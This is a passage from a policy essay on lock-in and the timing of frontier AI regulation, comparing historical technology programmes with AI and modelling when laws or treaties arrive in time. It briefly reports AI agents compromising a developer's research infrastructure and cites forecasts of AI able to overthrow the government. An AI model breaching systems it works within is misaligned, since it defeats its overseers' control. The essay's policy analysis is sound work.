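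| First warning | March 2023, the open letter asking for a six-month pause | The same |
| Closing | Still open while frontier training needs large, visible data centres; it may close without notice if developers train models that can do AI research without people | Still open for the United States while it leads, but only for a limited time |
| Reversal | None so far | None so far |

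## What the cases share, and which signals came before closure

Governments could still impose a verified halt on frontier training in late 2026, but several older windows have closed, and three programmes ended while their windows were still open. The table follows one window from each case. Where a window had not closed, the last two columns show the years until the programme ended or until December 2026, which is a minimum.

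| Case | First commitment | First warning | Closing | Reversal | Years from commitment to closing | Years from warning to closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY keyboard | 1867 | Unclear | Mid-1890s | None | About 28 | Unknown |
| Unescorted daylight bombing | 1933 | 1933 | Late 1939 | Early 1944 | 6–7 | 6–7 |
| Light-water reactor | June 1953 | May–June 1953 | June 1966 to end of 1967 | None | 13–14½ | 13–14½ |
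| MIRVs | Late 1964 | January 1967 | August 1968 | Partial, 1980s to 2010 | Nearly 4 | 1½ |
| AI weapons that choose their own targets (a ban) | August 2023 | November 2012 | Probably by 2026 | None | About 3 | About 14 |
| Nuclear aircraft | May 1946 | March 1953 | Still open in 1961 | March 1961 | At least 14 | At least 8 |
| Biological weapons | 1943 | 1967 | Still open in 1969 | November 1969 | At least 26 | At least 2 |
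| Safeguard | 1963 | 1964 | Still open in 1975 | 1975–76 | At least 12 | At least 11 |
| AI in military planning and targeting | 2017 | 2018 | Open | None | At least 9 | At least 8 |
| EU rules for particular uses of AI | April 2021 | July 2025 | Open | July 2026, a delay | At least 5 | At least 1 |
| Scale of frontier AI building | July 2019 | 2019 | Open for new contracts | None | At least 7 | At least 7 |
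| Verified halt to frontier training | July 2019 | March 2023 | Open | None | At least 7 | At least 3 |

In every closed case with a known first warning, that warning came at least a year and a half before the window closed. Warnings are still not a useful signal, because people also warned against the three programmes that governments stopped. Historians who know that a choice went badly will also usually find someone who opposed it.

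### How far the dates depend on judgment

Other reasonable dates would change most of these intervals. Counting the light-water reactor from the Navy's 1948 contract adds five years. Counting autonomous weapons from the Harpy instead of Replicator lengthens the interval from three years to nearly forty. Eslinger cites a March 1935 letter in which Chennault set out objections to Arnold's trials. Treating that letter as the first warning, instead of the Fort Knox exercise, shortens the interval by about two years.

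The reactor's closing date matters most. The closing date for bombing, late 1939, was the last chance to order an escort fighter in time for Schweinfurt, so it already includes the years needed to build one. The reactor's date is when utilities kept buying light-water reactors without price guarantees, and it does not include the time needed to build a rival. A full-size rival had to be on order by about 1960 to be running when the rush of orders began. Using 1960 as the closing date shortens the interval from 13 years to about 7, almost the same as for bombing.

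The earlier date also changes the explanation, because no supplier had offered an American utility a fixed-price plant by 1960. The fixed-price contracts and mass orders would then have come after the window closed, and the decision that mattered would be the choice of light water for Shippingport in 1953. Both dates are defensible because they apply to different actors. A firm with a rival design had until about 1960, while a government willing to pay utilities to wait had until 1966.

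In *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (2010), Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues met the same difficulty with two Dutch railways. The formal decision to build the Betuweroute, a freight line from Rotterdam towards Germany, came in 1996, but they judge that withdrawal had become impossible in 1992, when the cabinet began a formal planning procedure. The line cost 12.7% more than the 1996 estimate and 64.6% more than the 1992 one. For the high-speed line to Belgium, the corresponding overruns were 110% and 404%.

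### What the closed cases had in common

| Case | Dependent organization | Working product | Doctrine | Feared rival | What closed the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight bombing | The Air Corps | The B-17, though its tactics failed | Yes | At first the US Navy; Germany from 1938 | No single event; the time needed to build an escort |
| Light-water reactor | The suppliers, then the utilities | Small plants only | None | The Soviet Union in 1953, over prestige | Fixed-price contracts, then mass orders without guarantees |
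| MIRVs | The Air Force by 1970 | Yes, once tested | Covering more Soviet targets | The Soviet Union | The first flight test |
| AI weapons that choose targets | Armies that face jamming | In small numbers | Still forming | Yes | No single event; jamming made autonomy worth having |

Only the MIRV programme clearly had all four conditions, and it acquired them gradually. The feared rival was sometimes in the same country. According to Eslinger, the Army defended the Air Corps's budget during the Depression mainly because it feared the Navy would take over coastal defence.

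All four closed cases had a dependent organization and a product that worked at least in part. Some of the stopped programmes also had such a product, but no armed service relied on any of them. Dependence is therefore the best single candidate for what separates the two groups, though seven cases are few. A condition unrelated to the outcome but present in four of the seven cases would match the four closed ones by chance one time in 35. With five candidate conditions, the chance of at least one such match rises to about one in seven. The scoring may also be biased, because anyone who scores the cases knows how each one ended.

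Dependence can also develop after the window closes. The Air Force came to support MIRVs by 1970, after the first test had closed the window, so in that case dependence better explains why nobody reversed the decision than why the window closed.

The MIRV test was the only closing event whose date officials knew in advance and could postpone. The reactor's window closed over a year and a half as many utilities placed orders, none of them choosing for the industry as a whole.

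### Weapons, commercial goods and software

A government that is the only buyer can end a programme with one decision, as Kennedy did with the nuclear aircraft. Nobody could make that decision for all American utilities or all typists. But even a government that is the only buyer has less freedom when a rival state is building the same thing, which is why a ban on MIRVs needed two governments. Frontier AI has both problems because several companies sell to a very large number of customers, and the two governments best placed to restrain those companies are rivals.

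Weapons and commercial goods also get tested differently. Two days of heavy losses to German fighters settled whether bombers needed escorts. Cowan's comparison of reactor types used operating figures up to 1987, two decades after the orders that decided which type would dominate.

Software makes some changes much easier. The Pentagon replaced Claude in most of its classified work within months, and an army can add autonomy to a drone with a software update. But because software is easy to copy, a dangerous model is almost impossible to withdraw once its weights are public, whereas a hardware programme leaves factories and spare parts that inspectors can count.

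AI models may also spread dependence on their makers through the software they write. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) had models write a main program file and then four more files that did not need to use the same supplier's products. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, chose Google products in 75.6% of the main files and then kept to them 90.3% of the time. Five models could be compared with a control group. Four of them stuck with their maker's products 30 to 47 percentage points more often than the controls stuck with theirs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no difference. These models date from 2025, and the pattern in new code does not yet make it hard to switch suppliers, because an agent that writes such files quickly can also rewrite them.

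### Seven signals

Cantarelli and colleagues looked for sunk costs, a need for justification, escalating commitment and the closing-off of alternatives in the two railway projects, and found signs of all four. But both railways were built, so the test cannot show whether a cancelled project would have looked different. Each signal below therefore comes with a case where it would have misled an observer.

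| Signal | Where it appeared | How to measure it | Frontier AI in late 2026 | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official reasons change while spending continues | MIRVs | Reasons given to legislators each year, compared with the budget | Unclear | The nuclear aircraft had eight objectives in nine years |
| Other designs lose their last funding | Light-water reactor | Money for full-scale tests of rivals; date of the last order | Partly present | Neural networks, long neglected |
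| Orders run ahead of the evidence | Light-water reactor: 63 ordered, nine running | Commitments compared with plants running or revenue earned | Present | The P-30 fighter, 1936 |
| Buyers stay after guarantees end | Light-water reactor: 44 orders after June 1966 | Sales after a subsidy or fixed price ends | Not yet tested | Nuclear power as a whole |
| Careers depend on the programme | Daylight bombing | Share of senior posts held by people who rose through it | Forming | 7,000 contractor staff on the nuclear aircraft |
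| Outsiders can no longer check | MIRVs | Share of AI chips at known sites; smallest cluster that can train a frontier model | Not yet | The SS-9 alarm of 1969 |
| Attempts to leave go badly | Britain's gas-graphite programme | Time and cost of moving work to an alternative | Absent for the Pentagon's models | Reports of March 2026 about Claude |

Changing reasons are the weakest of the seven signals. In *Why MIRV?*, Krepon identifies five public arguments for the weapon, from negotiating leverage to covering more targets, and finds that advocates moved between them and sometimes contradicted themselves. Similarly, after the economic and environmental arguments for the Betuweroute had failed, politicians defended the line as a "strategic decision". But the nuclear aircraft and Safeguard also changed purpose, and both ended. A better test is whether spending falls when the main reason for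 it disappears. In a passage about MIRVs quoted in *The Origin of MIRV*, the physicist Richard Garwin recalled that after the 1972 treaty removed the threat of Soviet missile defences, "We did not really consider giving them up."

Nobody can yet run that test on frontier AI, because developers and officials cite economic growth, medical progress, safety research and competition with China, and none of these reasons has clearly lapsed. The signal would be present if Chinese developers fell far behind and American companies kept the same pace but gave new reasons for it.

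The loss of funding for alternatives is easy to date but tends to come late. According to an industry history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, France sold the last gas-graphite plant, to Spain, in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered one, although Britain was still building its own improved version. That last sale came in the same period as the closing, so it gave no advance notice. In AI, research on other subjects is still growing, but almost all the money for training at full scale goes to one design. Neural networks displaced symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand, once researchers had suitable chips, even though an observer in the 1980s might have concluded that symbolic AI had shut them out for good.

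Orders placed ahead of the evidence are the signal that shows most clearly in frontier AI. Anthropic owes slightly more in payments over the next year than it would take in at its current rate of revenue. Its customers were already paying for the product, though, whereas the utilities of the 1960s were buying plants several times larger than any in service. Large orders do not always commit the buyer to a design. Eslinger records that the Air Corps bought fifty P-30s, a two-seat fighter, in 1936, a year after an Air Corps board advised against all two-seat fighters. The fighters that later escorted bombers over Germany were still single-seaters.

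There is no evidence yet on whether AI buyers will stay after guarantees end. AI companies still depend on money from investors who are also their suppliers, so the test will come when that money gets scarcer. Even if buyers stay, that would not prove the market will keep growing. The reactor orders of 1966 and 1967 correctly indicated that light water had won, but anyone who took them as proof of continued growth in nuclear power would have been wrong within ten years.

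Officers' careers tied the Air Corps to the bomber, partly because the bomber's advocates were also campaigning for a separate service. Chennault recalled that the office of the Air Corps chief adopted the slogan "Fighters are obsolete", though he was not a neutral witness. The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command will create careers tied to AI in the same way. Barnett expects AI companies to resist restraint because people who doubt the benefits of advanced AI seldom end up leading them. Their employees' views vary more, as the staff statement on pacing development showed.

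Of the signals, the ability to check compliance bears most directly on a halt. Most AI computing power still sits in a few large data centres, but Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. People who want a programme to continue have a reason to announce that it is too late to stop, and the officials who raised the false alarm over the SS-9 wanted MIRVs. Besides Foster's testimony, Krepon quotes Laird in 1972 dismissing as "semantics" the question of whether the Soviet warheads were independently aimed. The ability to verify can also be regained. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union later accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties, despite deep distrust.

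Attempts to leave a technology are the best evidence, because they show directly how hard it is to switch. Britain waited 18 years for electricity from the first nuclear station it ordered as an alternative to light-water reactors. Reports in March 2026 that the US military was struggling to remove Claude proved a false alarm. The military changed suppliers quickly, but that does not show that the Pentagon could give up such models altogether, which it has not tried to do.

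Barnett warns that governments could pass a point of no return without noticing. This is probably right about capabilities, although American officials knew months ahead which opportunity a MIRV flight test would end. The warning is too pessimistic about money, careers and suppliers, which accountants and auditors can measure each year.

### The restraint that people forget

Bombers, reactors and MIRVs are well documented partly because they went ahead. Scholars have also studied how technologies rise much more than how they fall, which *Technologies in Decline* calls an "innovation bias". In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance, argues that people therefore underestimate how often governments and firms hold back. People remember new weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget weapons that nobody built. When they do remember one, they tend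 to assume it would never have worked.

Maas lists about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many need much more analysis. The essay's examples include radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up, and Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb. By Maas's count, states considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

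The main objection to the list is that some of the technologies were simply uneconomic. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after 1900 partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries are a plainer explanation. Batteries stored about five times as much energy for their weight in 2020 as in 1990, so those of 1900 were a severe handicap. A possible reply is that batteries improved slowly because electric cars had already lost to petrol cars, but, as with heavy-water reactors, this is impossible to observe. The objection is convincing for the electric car and much weaker for radiological weapons, which did not have to make a profit.

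Some entries also give causes that are too simple to draw lessons from. Maas attributes the end of the nuclear aircraft to risk and cost, but the lack of an agreed military purpose and the availability of missiles that could do the same job mattered at least as much. Maas credits treaties with ending American weather-control programmes, whereas Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* stresses public outcry, after which the government quietly cut funding for cloud seeding (scattering particles into clouds to make rain). Small-scale seeding against drought continued, so it is unclear whether the technology counts as abandoned.

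AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* applies a stricter test by asking whether somebody had a large incentive to pursue a technology but did not. It has investigated only geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It estimates that not running such trials for Covid-19 lost $1 trillion to $10 trillion in value. The large incentives answer the economic objection in those three cases, but AI Impacts has not investigated eleven other groups of plausible cases, from airships to fracking.

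We can't infer how often windows close from a dozen well-known histories, because the forgotten cases are mostly ones where the window stayed open. The seven signals probably look more reliable than they are, since an abandoned programme that showed several of them would have left few records. Accounting for these missing cases makes steering look more feasible than the famous cases suggest.

The nuclear aircraft is a less useful precedent for frontier AI. Maas finds that past restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work before it became profitable, when one institution owned it, or when the public disliked it. The nuclear aircraft had no profitable use during development, and a single government funded it. Frontier AI developers sell each new model to customers, and several companies in at least two countries compete to build the next one.

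## How early steering must start for frontier AI

Because frontier AI already earns money, governments will probably have less time to change its course than the United States had to stop the nuclear aircraft. Steering works only if the delay before someone decides to steer (*D*) plus the lead time until the decision takes effect (*L*) is shorter than the time the window stays open.

Forecasters disagree by decades about how long that will be. Governments have more control over the lead time, which they can cut by choosing faster policy instruments.

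### How long each instrument takes

A developer can change its own course within days. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. Changing contract terms takes longer. Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, about as long as the Pentagon then took to move most classified work off Claude.

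American states have needed one to two years to get from introducing a frontier AI bill to having a law in effect. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, took effect on 1 January 2026. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill a year earlier and added most of the duties on developers in July 2025. He had also proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Counting from that first attempt, the law took 23 months. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, in March 2025. Its starting date is 1 January 2027, 22 months later, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

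Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They turned its core into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments from the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

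Progress then slowed. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Stanciuc found three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them (2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models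 gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only 18 months after enactment. Congress has yet to pass it, and unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the next Congress passed the act by the end of 2027, most of it would apply by mid-2029, two and a half years after the draft appeared.

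The White House can move faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But a later president can drop such a demand more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

Treaties vary the most in how long they take. Canada's landmine treaty came into force 29 months after Canada invited other governments to negotiate. The 1972 treaty on missile defences came into force nearly three years after the talks opened and almost six after President Johnson first proposed them. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began in 2013, and their next decision is due in 2028. A verified halt to AI training would also need chip-monitoring equipment that does not yet exist, so five years is only a guess at how long it would take to arrange, and could be too low.

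| Instrument | Example | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own pause | OpenAI, July 2026 | Days |
| Contract terms | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause | 6 months |
| State law | SB 53 | 12 months from the bill; 23 from its vetoed predecessor |
| State law | RAISE Act | 22 months from the bill |
| Federal law | SAFE AI Act, if Congress passes it by the end of 2027 | 2½ years for most measures |
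| EU law | The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models | 3.1 years |
| Treaty | Landmines; missile defences | 2½ to nearly 6 years |

### Forecasts of AI that does AI research

Barnett and others expect the window for a halt to close by the time AI can do AI research without people. AI had sped up parts of that research by late 2026, and forecasts of when it will take over the rest differ widely.

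| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | A couple of years, possibly months |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One in three within a year |
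| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Expert panel | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |

These forecasts are about different outcomes. OpenAI's date is a company's goal, and the system it describes would still have human supervisors. Erdil's "full automation" presumably covers far more than AI research, so the two dates are compatible. Christiano's figure, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is for an outcome well beyond automated research.

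The main disagreement is about how much AI could improve if computing power stayed fixed. Better AI systems could use the same chips more efficiently, which would produce still better systems, and so on. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives this loop a 10–20% chance of producing a huge jump within three years because there is little evidence for it. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

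Patel has moved towards Kokotajlo's view because of AI's results in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI systems are strongest where people can check the answer, and that AI companies mostly want recipes that measurably work. The systems have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, including a Millennium Prize problem that took 88 hours, without showing much ability to ask deep questions. Patel thinks AI research rewards the same persistence. But checking a proof takes little computing, while testing an idea about training often means training a model, which takes chips and time. This difference weakens the comparison and favours Erdil.

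The expert panel's date is the latest, and it is conditional. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed the panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that such AI exists at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without the condition, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 2047.

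The panel seems to have underestimated near-term progress. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Forecasts from people who expect change soon have been unstable too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" (the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. Yet in 2025 Kokotajlo and a colleague, Eli Lifland, had moved their dates later, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*. Any plan that relies on one median may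 therefore be out of date within months.

### The chance of arriving in time

The simplest model gives the window the same chance of closing every year. If its median life is *m* years, the chance that it is still open halves every *m* years. After a delay *D* and a lead time *L*, that chance is

exp(−0.693 × (*D* + *L*) / *m*)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Patel's couple of years gives an *m* of 2, and Erdil's 2040 gives an *m* of 13, if full automation is what closes the window. Christiano's one in three within a year works out at about 1.7.

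| What a government does | *D* + *L* | Chance if *m* = 2 | Chance if *m* = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a contract clause now | 0.5 years | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Starts a two-year law now | 2 years | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Starts a two-year law next year | 3 years | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Starts a five-year treaty now | 5 years | 0.18 | 0.77 |

A year's delay in starting the law costs 15 percentage points if the median is two years and about 5 if it is thirteen.

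The assumption of a constant yearly chance fits Erdil's views quite well. With a median of thirteen years, it gives a 15% chance that the window closes within three years, which is in the middle of Erdil's 10–20% range for a sudden jump. It fits the expert panel's forecast less well. With a median of 2050, a constant yearly chance would put a quarter of the probability before about 2036, but the panel put a quarter before 2039.

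Suppose instead that the closing date is equally likely to fall at any moment between now and twice the median. With a median of two years, the chances for the law started now, the law started next year and the treaty are 0.50, 0.25 and zero. With a median of thirteen years, they are 0.92, 0.88 and 0.81. So under either assumption about the closing date, the treaty looks too slow on Patel's forecast and reasonably safe on Erdil's. An instrument whose lead time equals the median has even odds by definition, however the closing date is distributed. Cutting a year from the lead time helps exactly as much as starting a year sooner, because the chances depend only on the sum of the lead time and the delay before starting.

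Other assumptions could move the numbers either way. Better algorithms or untracked chips might close the window before AI can do research by itself. But frightened governments can shorten lead times, as the US Army did when it found an escort fighter in 1943.

### When waiting is the better choice

Acting early also has a price, and frontier AI may turn out not to need the steering. Suppose the chance that it does is *p*, that steering then brings a benefit *B*, and that it costs *c* whether or not anyone needed it. A government that acts now expects *pB* − *c*. A government that waits until it knows pays only if steering proves necessary, but there is a chance *q* that the window shuts in the meantime, so it expects *p*(1 − *q*)(*B* − *c*). Acting now is better when

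*q* > *c*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(*B* − *c*))

With a benefit of 100, a cost of 5 and a 20% chance that steering is needed, acting now is worth 15. Waiting would be worth 19 if the window were certain to stay open, but it is worth less than 15 once *q*, the chance that the window closes during the wait, passes 0.21. If the median time until the window closes is two years, *q* reaches 0.21 after about eight months. If the median is thirteen years, a government can wait more than four years.

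The answer depends heavily on the cost and on how likely the need is. The table gives the value of *q* above which acting now is better, with the benefit still at 100.

| Cost of acting now | Steering needed with chance 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | Never | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 15 | Never | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The formula leaves out the lead time, which matters when the window is short. If the median time until the window closes is two years, a two-year law has only an even chance of arriving in time, so its expected benefit is 50 and the threshold rises from 0.21 to 0.44. The chance that the window closes during a one-year wait is 0.29, which is below that threshold. On these figures the government should wait a year before starting the law, provided the year settles whether it needs one. For a measure that takes six months, the threshold is 0.25, so the government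 should start now. A short window is therefore a better reason to choose fast measures than to rush slow ones.

Waiting is useful only if people learn more about whether AI needs steering. Otherwise, the delay just uses up part of the window. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. It presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law requires developers to disclose how they manage risks and lets the state check those disclosures. A law of this kind imposes little burden and makes waiting more useful.

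The cost of acting early should also include the harm an early law might do. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, whereas the federal bills of December leave stronger state laws alone. If Congress had passed the draft, it would have set national rules but kept fifty state legislatures from experimenting with their own. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, similarly criticizes a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October, calling it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and fearing it would forestall stronger rules later. Nobody can test that fear until Congress passes such a law, but the EU's experience gives it only limited support, since legislators there amended their act within eight months. If a weak first law raised the cost of acting early from 5 to 15, the threshold would rise to 0.71,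 and waiting a year would be better even on Patel's forecast.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. One argument made in the discussion with Kokotajlo is that if a pause came now, "people still won't understand what's at stake". That is a reason to delay a pause, the most burdensome measure, but a much weaker reason to delay measures that impose little burden.

### Which work should come first

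In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) concluded that early effort on a distant danger should go mainly into setting the field's direction and recruiting and training people. A field's direction takes years to change, people who learn skills early can use them for longer, and new recruits can recruit others. Ord thought most direct work on the problem should come later, when people can see what they face and are less likely to solve the wrong problem.

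For frontier AI, this suggests starting now to train inspectors and auditors, develop chip monitoring and open contacts with China, while leaving the exact limits on models until later. In the EU's AI Act, the enforcement office has held up better than the fixed threshold.

In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a further reason to start early. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive, and more people will work on it as it approaches. They will have time to help if it arrives late, but if it arrives soon, only work already done will count. Cotton-Barratt argued that society might therefore be investing too little in preparing for an early arrival of advanced AI, even if that was unlikely.

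In the calculation above, a government that gives 20% weight to Patel's median and 80% to Erdil's loses about 7 percentage points by starting a two-year law a year late. Nearly half of that loss comes from the forecast it thinks unlikely. The argument is weaker than in 2015 in one respect, because far more people now work on AI safety and each additional person adds less, but planning only for the most likely date is still a mistake.

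Preparation can be valuable even if the government never needs to steer. Suppose the government will decide in a year whether it needs a treaty, and preparing in the meantime would cut the treaty's lead time from five years to two. If the median forecast is two years, preparing raises the chance that the treaty is ready in time from 0.13 to 0.35. If the median is thirteen years, it raises the chance from 0.73 to 0.85. With a 20% chance of needing the treaty and a benefit of 100 from having it, the preparation is worth up to 4.6 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Nobody has measured what the preparation would cost or how many years it would save, but its value depends much less on the forecast than the treaty's value does.

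Several proposals would keep options open with fairly few drawbacks. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would let the government use such means quickly, while the slower parts of the act took shape. Its sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so states such as California could set stricter rules if the federal ones proved too weak. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about much else, both think the United States should stop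 antagonising China if the two countries may one day need a treaty.

Restricting one model may do little to slow a company's AI development. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra model further, after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but about 85% of that reduction was shifted to other models. To slow development as a whole, a standby power would have to cover a company's total computing, which the government would first need to be able to measure.
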